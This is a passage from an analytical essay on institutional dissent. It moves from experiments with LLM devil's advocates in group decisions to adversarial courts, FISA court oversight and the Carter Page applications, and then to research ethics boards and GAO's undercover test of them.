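Only the version that challenged the tool and took part throughout significantly improved accuracy. The gain was small, at 0.135 on a standardized scale, and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.047, with four versions tested). Challenging the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, had no significant effect. The groups with the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest and their teammates' information as less useful. The lower satisfaction found in 1986 can evidently arise even when the objector is a machine.

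Junior staff might gain the most from an objector who cannot be punished for speaking. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in South Korea, split into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led seniors to prefer a cautious option and juniors a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages.

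Juniors in those groups rated the experience at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. One said that the model's objections made them feel less conspicuous. This fits what Nemeth told Schlitz, that a majority's power lies in its unanimity and that even a mistaken challenge frees other people to disagree. But the decisions stayed largely the same, and across the whole experiment about 80% matched the seniors' preferences. A junior quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a related paper, thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI.

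James Thomson described the same pattern in Ball's case, where people were more satisfied but the decision did not change. This evidence doesn't show that the software failed, since the tasks had no correct answer and the seniors may have had good reasons for caution. But an organization that judged such a tool by how staff felt about it could mistake ritual review for influence.

In the other half of the groups, the junior could also send an objection privately to the model, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors. Instead, juniors rated how safe it felt to speak at 3.17 on average, compared with 4.25 without AI. Several said the group had overlooked the views they sent through the model. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

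The juniors' objections were sincere, but the seniors thought they came from the AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, attributes the problem to hidden authorship combined with distrust of AI messages. This fits Nemeth's finding that people respond to who they think is objecting. The evidence is suggestive at most, because only 12 juniors used the private channel and nobody tested whether seniors would have listened to the same words under a junior's name.

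People can't dismiss an objector for being an AI if they don't know it is one. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 participants, some in all-human groups of three and others in groups with one or two undisclosed AI teammates. Participants correctly identified an AI teammate only 31% of the time. In groups of two people and one "contrarian" AI, psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to speak up, was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower than in all-human groups, and independent raters scored the discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower.

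Including one contrarian AI in a group made the conversation worse but improved individual performance on one of the three tasks. After discussing how to rank items for surviving a winter crash, people who had worked with the AI improved more against an expert ranking than people in all-human groups, by about 0.85 standard deviations. There was no such gain on an ethical dilemma or a creative writing task.

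Disagreement may not have caused that gain, because people who worked with two *supportive* AIs also improved more than the all-human groups. Nor may it fully explain the bad atmosphere. The contrarian AIs used more negative and moralizing language than human participants did, so people may have been reacting partly to their tone. An institution could hardly adopt the method, since it depends on deceiving members about who they are working with.

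The largest recent improvement in decisions comes from an experiment that combined objections with other help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that each member had some facts that the others lacked and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without being told which candidate was best, and could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly.

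Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Most participants in the assisted groups saw at least one devil's advocate message, but nearly all saw a summary too, so the experiment cannot show how much the objections contributed. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an earlier and larger hidden-profile experiment, suggests that facilitation alone may not be enough. It tested human and GPT-4o facilitators with 1,475 people in 281 groups. The GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither type of facilitator significantly improved their decisions. But the two experiments used different tasks and models, so the devil's advocate messages are only one possible reason for the different results.

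The scoring in the later experiment also makes the result harder to interpret. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Their members also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout after the others had found the answer, which is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose. Sincere disagreement was also present before the model intervened, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate.

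## Opposing lawyers in court, and courts that hear only one side

In most of the laboratory experiments, the devil's advocates gained nothing if the group changed its mind. A trial lawyer also argues a side that someone else chose, but has a client who wants to win.

Legal systems differ in how much they rely on opposing lawyers. In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather evidence, call their own witnesses and question the other side's, and a judge or jury decides based on what they present. In an inquisitorial procedure, a judge or another official directs the search for evidence. A French investigating magistrate, for example, must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* links the adversarial system with the common law tradition and the inquisitorial system with the civil law tradition, but treats the choice between them as a matter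 of degree. Inquisitorial courts also hear defence lawyers, and the *contradictorium* in canonization causes combined an official inquiry with opposing parties.

People in court don't assume that lawyers believe what they argue. In England and Wales, barristers must generally accept a suitable case whatever they think of the client. The rules of a trial make it difficult for judges to dismiss lawyers' objections, even though Nemeth's experiments might suggest that they would. Lawyers also have a reason to persist, which Nemeth thinks role-players lack, and they can see much of the other side's evidence. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, American prosecutors have had to hand over evidence that favours the accused and could affect the verdict or sentence.

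The judge must also rule when a lawyer objects to a question or an exhibit, and an appeal court can review the ruling later. The court's duty to answer the lawyers is only partial, because an American jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict.

### Why partisans can cost less than a neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses an economic model to explain why a court might hire two partisans rather than a single investigator to look at both sides.

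In the model, a decision-maker starts with a default decision and can move away from it in either of two opposite directions. Suppose a judge is inclined to award a middling sum in damages, and there may be evidence for a higher award (cause A), a lower one (cause B), or both. Searching for evidence on one cause costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the chance that the evidence exists and the search finds it. If searches find evidence for only one cause, the decision moves in that direction. If they find evidence for both, it cancels out and the default stands, as it does when they find none. The judge cannot see how hard anyone searched, so the searchers' pay can depend only on the decision.

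Paying a neutral investigator when the default stands would reward doing nothing, so the investigator receives a reward *w* only when the evidence overturns it. Consider an investigator who plans to search cause A and is deciding whether to search B as well. The second search succeeds with probability *x*. If the first search failed, which has probability 1 − *x*, the new evidence earns the reward. If the first search succeeded, which has probability *x*, the new evidence cancels the old and destroys the reward. The expected gain from the second search is therefore *x*(1 − 2*x*)*w*, which covers its cost only if:

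*w* ≥ *K* / (*x*(1 − 2*x*))

An advocate receives a reward only when the decision goes their way. That happens when the advocate finds evidence and the opponent does not, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). Each advocate therefore needs:

*w* ≥ *K* / (*x*(1 − *x*))

Here are the results when *x* is 0.25 and *K* is 1.

| | One neutral investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reward | 8 | 5.33 each |
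| Chance of earning it | 37.5% | 18.75% each |
| Total expected pay | 3 | 2 |
| Total search cost | 2 | 2 |
| Surplus pay | 1 | 0 |

The gap widens as evidence becomes easier to find. At *x* = 0.4, the neutral investigator needs a reward of 12.5 and each advocate needs 4.17. Once *x* reaches 0.5, no reward of this kind will get the neutral investigator to search both sides, because the second search is at least as likely to destroy the reward as to earn it. An investigator who searches one side at a time does best to stop after finding something, whatever the reward. In the model, this behavior comes entirely from how the investigator is paid, though an observer might attribute it to confirmation bias.

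The model leaves out a magistrate's professional pride, which might motivate the second search without any reward. It also assumes that the judge cannot pay for the evidence itself. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that depend on both the information provided and the decision, and concludes that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, especially under advocacy.

Shin reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. In his model, the adversarial procedure is better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the side more likely to have the evidence, and treat that side's failure to produce any as a sign that it doesn't exist.

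### Hidden and slanted evidence

The numbers in the table depend on everyone handing over what they find. A neutral investigator who finds evidence for both causes, which happens one time in 16 at *x* = 0.25, could hide the evidence for one of them and collect the reward. An advocate has the same motive to hide unhelpful evidence, but the opponent has a motive to find it. That motive helps only if the opponent can get at the evidence, which is why courts need rules like the one in *Brady*.

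Parties can also distort evidence, for instance by coaching a witness or choosing an expert whose views suit them. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, model a dispute in which either party can misrepresent evidence in its own favour at a cost. Hearing from the parties may give the decision-maker more information, but the parties spend some of their money distorting it.

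Selective evidence can mislead a judge even when every item is true. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable item each party produces, and an ideal neutral inquiry that averages all the evidence. Suppose five honest appraisers value a damaged house at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 34. The average is 16. If each side shows the judge only its best figure, the judge sees 10 and 34, and splitting the difference gives 22. If the values were evenly spread, the two methods would agree. The parties usually know more than an outside investigator, so Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better.

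### Experiments on search and fairness

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker collected the best-known experiments on the two procedures in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*. In one, law students investigated a case by buying facts about it one at a time. Some represented a party and others worked for the court. When the early facts went against their client, students representing a party kept buying longer than those working for the court. But because only the side with the weaker case searched harder, the evidence the judge saw was more evenly balanced than the facts of the case.

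Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind had earlier tested whether opposing lawyers keep a decision-maker from forming an opinion too soon. They led some participants to expect that the accused had acted unlawfully. That expectation influenced judgments less when two opposing lawyers presented the evidence than when one lawyer presented it all. This supports Gray's argument that a judge who has to argue both sides easily settles on one of them.

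Other experiments in the book measured how fair the procedures seemed to participants. Those who played the accused rated the adversarial procedure as fairer and more satisfying, even when they lost. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects always preferred adversarial procedures, whichever kind their own country used. People may value having someone on their side, but a procedure that feels fair can still produce wrong decisions.

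In 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek tested how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures uncover a fact that one party wants to hide. The adversarial procedure uncovered more when the opponent had a clue to the damaging fact, but the inquisitorial procedure did better when the opponent had no idea that it existed. This suggests that an objector's motivation helps little if the objector doesn't know where to look.

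### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

An adversarial system also needs both sides to have enough money to investigate. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find in their model that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. They add that an inquisitorial system may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas in an adversarial system the parties' wealth limits that spending.

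The best evidence on how much a poor defendant's lawyer matters comes from Philadelphia. From April 1993, a court clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, a non-profit with salaried staff. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rotation as a natural experiment to study 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

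Many defendants later changed lawyers, because of conflicts of interest or because they found the money to hire their own. At formal arraignment, public defenders represented only 59% of the defendants originally assigned to them, and 16% of those originally assigned to appointed counsel. Defendants who switch may have unusual cases, which could bias a comparison based on the lawyers they ended up with. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment and scaled up the difference in outcomes to allow for the switching.

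The clearest effect was on life sentences. Of the defendants assigned to appointed counsel, 26.2% received one, compared with 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders. After scaling and statistical controls, Anderson and Heaton estimated that having a public defender cut the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%, and expected time in prison by 24%, or about two and a half years.

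The headline finding, a 19% reduction in murder convictions, is much less secure. Courts convicted 56.5% of one group and 54.3% of the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The 19% estimate depends on the statistical controls, and it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Public defenders made no detectable difference to whether a defendant was found guilty of any charge.

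They seem to have helped largely by persuading more clients to plead guilty. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to do so on at least some charges. Anderson and Heaton suggest that these clients avoided murder convictions and life sentences by admitting to lesser offences, while appointed lawyers took more cases to trial without winning many more acquittals. Noval similarly thought that a Promoter of the Faith should know which points to concede.

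Anderson and Heaton attribute the gap to differences in pay and independence. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They therefore earned more for extra days at trial but not for extra preparation. One appointed lawyer told the researchers he thought time with the client was "highly overrated". The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators when they needed them, and had their own budget for expert witnesses, whereas appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money.

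The appointed lawyers also relied on judges for future work. Lawyers told the researchers that judges with crowded dockets preferred counsel who moved cases along. Some described appointments as political favours, though most thought this had become rarer. The judge who appointed a lawyer did not necessarily try the case, and at least one appointed lawyer denied that such considerations affected anyone's work.

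The rotation shows that having a public defender mattered, but it cannot separate the effects of pay, teamwork and independence. The evidence for those separate effects comes from interviews with 20 judges and lawyers, and Anderson himself had worked for the defender organization for eight years. A study of federal courts by Radha Iyengar, which Anderson and Heaton cite, offers some indirect support for the role of pay. In federal courts, which paid appointed lawyers by the hour, public defenders reduced expected sentences by only 16%, compared with 31% in Philadelphia, though the federal cases were also much less serious.

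### A court without an opponent

Some courts work without an opposing lawyer. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on requests to spy on foreign powers and their agents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The judges normally hear these applications *ex parte*, meaning from one side only, because a target who knew about a wiretap would stop talking.

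The lack of an opponent also makes appeals one-sided. Congress set up a second court to review refusals, so the government can appeal when it loses, but no opposing party knows enough to appeal when the government wins. Since 2015, however, the judges have been able to refer legal questions to the higher court themselves.

Between 1979 and 2012 the surveillance court approved about 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. These figures, which critics often cite as proof that the court is a rubber stamp, cover only final applications. The government first submits a proposed version, which the court's staff examine, and can correct or withdraw it before filing. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators that in three months of 2013 the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

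The Justice Department still counts final applications, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts proposed ones. By the Administrative Office's count, the court received 1,614 applications in 2017. It refused 26 entirely and 50 in part, and modified 391. The office's report *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024* lists 352 applications for that year.

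So the judges were changing many requests. Government lawyers may also have prepared better applications because they expected questions, just as postulators had reason to prepare better causes. But a judge who hears only from the applicant is unlikely to notice a fact the applicant left out.

### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor him as a suspected Russian agent, and it later renewed the order three times. A different judge approved each of the four applications. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions.

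One omission concerned Page's dealings with another US agency, which had approved him as a contact between 2008 and 2013. He had told that agency about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers, but the FBI used one of these relationships as grounds for suspicion without telling the court that he had reported it. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering it. In 2020 the Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

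Page could have corrected the omission himself if he had been in court. A substitute lawyer would have needed access to the FBI's files or to someone at the other agency. Block and colleagues found much the same in the laboratory, where opponents did better only if they had a clue to what was missing.

The Inspector General then checked a sample of 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the remaining 25 all contained apparent errors or statements without adequate support. The Justice Department later judged very few of these errors important. The Page case was therefore unusually bad, but the judges had also missed many smaller mistakes.

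Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the Page case shows the value of requiring a sworn application, because the Inspector General could check it line by line. That is a fair point about accountability, but the check came more than two years after the last order and depended on unusual political interest in one target.

### Outside advisers

In 2015 Congress gave the surveillance court a partial substitute for opposing counsel. The USA FREEDOM Act required the court to keep a list of security-cleared outsiders who could serve as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. A judge had to appoint one when a case raised a novel or significant question of law, unless the judge found it inappropriate. In other cases the judge could choose to appoint one. An amicus advises the court and does not represent the target of the surveillance.

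An objection can have an effect even when the judge rejects it. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, in an early appointment as amicus, objected to the FBI's searches for evidence of ordinary crimes in communications it had collected for intelligence purposes. Judge Thomas Hogan rejected her argument but ordered the government to report certain uses of such searches.

Three years later, the amici argued that the FBI's procedures for searching for Americans' communications were inadequate, partly because the bureau did not keep separate records of those searches. Judge James Boasberg found the procedures deficient in October 2018, and the review court upheld him on the record-keeping in July 2019. The FBI then changed its rules. Assigned objectors with access to secret material, arguing before a judge who had to give reasons, helped to defeat the government in a case it would otherwise probably have won.

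Judges have used amici in only a small fraction of cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report each year how many amici judges appointed, who they were, and how often judges found an appointment inappropriate. None of the four Page applications had an amicus. The 2015 law was aimed at hard legal questions, but the problems with those applications were mainly factual.

Congress changed the arrangement again in 2024. It required the court to appoint an amicus for its annual review of the Section 702 program, with exceptions, but limited amici to the issues that the court identifies. This limit makes it hard for them to point out an issue the court has missed. Elizabeth Goitein criticised the limit in testimony for the Brennan Center (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter limits on surveillance. She also said the law favours former government personnel when the court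 selects amici.

### The law in late 2026

Section 702 let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The surveillance court reviewed only the general procedures, once a year. The law expired on 12 June 2026, but existing orders remain valid until their end dates. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a Brennan Center calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

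According to the Congressional Research Service, the government would then generally have to seek an individual order for each target under the part of the law it used for Carter Page. Amici can still take part, because the provision allowing them is in a section that did not expire. But unless judges appoint them more often, the change would lead to many more hearings with only one side present.

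Congress had not agreed on a renewal by 18 November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for one before the new Congress took office, over the objections of privacy advocates. The main dispute is over searches for Americans' messages within the collected data. The FBI approved these searches internally and counted 7,413 of them in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022.

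Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a bill the House passed in April that would require FBI attorneys to approve the searches and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review them every month. In June, the Senate voted against taking it up. Civil society groups want the FBI to get a warrant or another court order first. A warrant would add a decision by an independent judge and a sworn statement that someone could check later, but still no one to argue against the search, because a judge considering a warrant also normally hears only from the government.

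The court's latest decision on the program may contain relevant evidence, but the government has not published it. In April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for its release. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration misused Section 702 and is breaking the law by keeping the court's criticism secret. Until the decision is public, outsiders cannot check that claim or see which objections the judge accepted.

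## Research ethics boards

A research ethics board, like the surveillance court, normally hears only from the applicant. The members have to find the problems themselves, so the board is both objector and decider. (Hospital ethics committees, which advise on the care of individual patients, are separate bodies.)

### Tuskegee and the 1974 law

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, to record how untreated syphilis develops. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the men who were ill.

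Peter Buxtun, who worked on venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, wrote to his superiors in 1966 to object to the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1969 officials convened a panel, mostly of doctors, which advised them to continue. Buxtun eventually gave his material to a journalist, and the Associated Press published the story in 1972. Only then did the government offer the surviving men treatment. Buxtun's objection was sincere and correct, but the people who received it were running the study and could overrule him.

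In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution seeking federal health funding for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up a board to review that research. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles. Researchers should respect people's right to decide for themselves, protect them from harm, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

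Federal rules based on those principles now cover research that the main government departments fund, as well as trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. Other privately funded research, such as a study of a new surgical technique, can fall outside the rules.

### One trial's path through a board

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the review process. A university cardiologist who wants to test an experimental heart drug, for example, sends the board a protocol, which is the detailed plan of the trial, and the consent form that patients will sign.

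The board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the university. Members with a conflicting interest in the trial may not review it. Because the drug is experimental, the board has to discuss the trial at a meeting attended by a majority of members, including a non-scientist. One experienced member can review some studies alone if the studies involve no more than "minimal risk", meaning the kind of risk people meet in daily life or a routine medical examination. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, needs no board review.

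To approve the trial, the board must find that:

- the researchers have minimized the risks;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of patients is fair;
- patients will have enough information to decide whether to take part;
- the researchers will protect patients' privacy.

The board can approve the trial, reject it or require changes. If it wants a clearer consent form or an extra safety test, the cardiologist must make the changes before enrolling anyone. Having to satisfy the objectors is a stronger requirement than having to answer them. The university's leaders cannot overrule a rejection.

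After approval, the cardiologist must report unexpected problems, and the board must review the trial again at least once a year. A 2017 revision of the rules removed the yearly review for many low-risk studies.

No member ever has to argue against the trial. In England, where the Health Research Authority, a national body, coordinates 60 to 70 committees, a "lead reviewer" introduces each study, and a form suggests ten topics to consider. Sidaway, Collett and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, collected the views of 151 members at training days. When asked how they reached an opinion, members mentioned discussion far more than anything else, and said they commonly reached consensus. A lead reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a study can say so, and does not have to write out its difficulties as the Promoter of the Faith did.

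### What members talk about

Boards spend much of their effort on the consent form. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But in half the reviews they did not compare the risks with the benefits, which a board must do before it can approve a study. In 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they did not address ways to reduce the risk.

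These figures cover only what the panels discussed. A member may have considered the risks before the meeting and found nothing to raise. But if nobody mentions the balance of risks and benefits, members have no chance to disagree about it.

Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, examined 38 studies from around the world. In several of them, doctors and scientists dominated the discussion. Lay members, who might be expected to ask the awkward questions, tended to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists for the rest. They mostly saw their job as giving a layperson's view, and few saw themselves as advocates for research participants.

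How lay members see their role may affect how freely they speak. In one study that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed, non-scientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards, who were also outsiders, saw themselves as experts on their own communities. An ethics board could try giving its lay member a similar role, such as speaking for the participants, though nobody appears to have tested whether that would change the board's decisions.

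Non-scientists' experience of serving on boards also differs between institutions. According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, the 28 non-scientists on boards at the National Institutes of Health said that they contributed actively and that others listened to them. In studies of academic health centres, non-scientists and members from outside the institution reported feeling ill prepared and not respected.

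Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which mix of members or what training makes a board most effective. Most of the studies they reviewed were surveys or interviews, which can show who feels ignored but not whether the board missed a danger as a result.

### GAO's undercover test

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told a House subcommittee how his investigators at GAO had directly tested whether boards notice danger, by sending them a dangerous study. They invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" products in official guidance. The investigators had no expertise in the subject and wrote the protocol from information on the internet, leaving parts of it vague. They also forged a medical licence and a CV for the researcher.

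They sent the protocol to three independent boards, meaning boards outside any organization that conducts or sponsors research. The first told them to simplify the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level. They did, and the board unanimously approved the study, calling the device "probably very safe" in its minutes.

The investigators had told this board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had already cleared their device for sale, so the board did not assess the risk any further. It could have searched the FDA's public database, which had no record of any clearance. The protocol also mentioned animal safety tests, but the board never asked for the results.

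The second board did ask for them. The third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked where and when the tests would take place. The investigators could not answer such detailed requests and withdrew. An employee of the second board later called the protocol "junk". A member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it. But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence or CV.

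The investigators also set up a board. They gave it a website, advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which added it to a public directory. A real company asked it to approve a new clinic for an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery. The investigators refused, but they could legally have approved the clinic without registering the board, because the trial was privately funded and did not involve a product that the FDA regulates.

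HHS then approved the fake company's formal promise to follow the ethics rules, which would have let it apply for federal research money. In its application for this approval, the company named the fake board to review its studies. Officials told Kutz that three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. The officials did not think more checking would be worthwhile even with more staff, because they expected the later funding application process to expose false claims.

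ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had mistakenly believed that its members' professional credentials protected the system. It agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and to allow no new subjects into existing ones, and it later closed. HHS added notices to its website explaining that registering a board did not mean HHS had judged it competent.

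One approval out of three is weak evidence of how often boards fail, particularly because the investigators had picked boards whose initial paperwork looked lighter. The test is better evidence of how much boards differ. One board considered the protocol safe even though two others found it alarming, and a sponsor needs only one approval to start.

### Boards that charge for reviews

All three boards in the test were independent. According to GAO, independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only about 2% of registered American boards. Some of the later increase may be temporary, because the pandemic disrupted research at universities and hospitals, but the independent share had already reached 41% in 2020. A federal rule that took effect that year may raise the share further. It requires most federally funded studies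 at several institutions to use a single board, and independent boards have more experience with such reviews.

Sponsors like independent boards partly because they are fast. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards attached to research institutions took about 18. Independent boards often meet every week and can pay their members. University boards rely largely on unpaid academics with other work to do, and may try to improve a study's design as well as judge whether it is safe.

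The worry is that a company earning money from each review has a reason to please the sponsors who pay for it. The appointed lawyers in Philadelphia similarly depended on judges for their next case. University boards also face pressure, since their members review colleagues' work and the university benefits when a study attracts a grant. Kutz did not send the fake protocol to any university boards, so his test cannot show which kind of board is more careful.

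Private equity firms have bought and merged many independent boards. Two of the resulting companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed. A large company can more easily afford to lose a client than a small one can, so it may be more willing to reject a study. But if its procedures have a weakness like Coast's, many more trials will be exposed to it.

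### Whether boards protect anyone

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, gathered 43 studies of American boards. They found that boards varied widely, but found very little about whether review makes participants safer. A later and broader review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found that boards' structures and protocols were the most common research subject, covered in 53% of papers. It also noted several studies in which American boards interpreted the same guidelines differently.

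Two federal agencies oversee the roughly 2,300 American boards counted by the Government Accountability Office, but they inspect only a small share each year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, while the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that combined rate, the agencies would need about 17 years to inspect every board once, even with no repeat visits.

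Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections check whether a board follows the rules, such as having enough members and keeping minutes. Neither agency has assessed how well boards protect people. The Government Accountability Office acknowledged that this is hard, because no validated measure exists and sponsors, researchers and regulators also affect participants' safety. It recommended that the agencies find ways to measure effectiveness and work out how many inspections they need. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes both agencies, agreed.

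Evaluating research ethics boards has probably become harder since 2025, when the US Department of Health and Human Services closed its advisory committee on human research protections and cut staff at the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). The committee would have been an obvious place to develop a measure of effectiveness, and OHRP was already inspecting very few boards.

A board's failures come to light after a trial goes badly wrong. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research centre, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants knew about them. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man who was not licensed to practise medicine in the US. Kutz reports that the FDA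 found the board had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to supervise the trial adequately.

Board members in England were more confident in their system. When Sidaway and colleagues asked how they knew they had done a good job, the most common answer was feedback from researchers, officials or other members. A few pointed to changes in protocols, and others to the rarity of disasters among the thousands of studies committees had reviewed. That record is some reassurance, but serious harm might be rare without review too, since most researchers do not want to hurt anyone and many studies are harmless.

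### The cost of delay

Some critics think boards do more harm than good. In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argued that officials had extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and other social research without good evidence that they were needed. The law professor Carl Schneider attacked the whole system in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). Simon Whitney, a doctor with legal training, argued in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that excessive review holds back medical research.

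Critics of research ethics boards argue that people notice the harm from approving a trial more than the harm from delaying a treatment. If a board approves a trial and a participant dies, there is a victim, an investigation and somebody to blame. If a board delays a good treatment, the patients who die in the meantime do not know that it could have saved them. A cautious board member therefore has good reason to ask for another change to a trial before approving it.

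In 2011, Whitney and Schneider proposed a way to estimate how many deaths these delays cause. The basic idea is to multiply the number of deaths a treatment prevents each year by the length of the delay in years. Suppose a treatment would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a board takes 18 weeks to approve its trial instead of three, like those that spoke to GAO. If every later step is also delayed by the extra 15 weeks, about 290 people die who would otherwise have lived (1,000 × 15/52).

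That figure depends on generous assumptions. The treatment has to work, and many do not. If only one in ten such treatments succeeded, the expected loss would be 29 deaths per trial. The board's approval also has to be what is delaying the trial, which might equally be waiting for money, staff or patients. And the 18 weeks come from just two boards. Even so, 29 deaths is a large loss to set against a slightly clearer consent form, so boards have reason to ask whether each change is worth the wait.

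There is nearly as little evidence on delay as on protection. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) found that review was likely to be burdensome in only one area, research at several centres, because several local boards had to review the same study. The single-board rule now addresses much of that problem. They also noted that no national system collected evidence on how review affects research.

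Defenders reply that critics overlook benefits that a count of rejections doesn't capture. Researchers who expect a board to read their protocol may never propose a reckless study, and those who do may have to make it safer before anyone enrols. In the case of GAO's fake device, for example, the second board's questions stopped the study, but the investigators withdrew it, so the board's records need not have shown a refusal.

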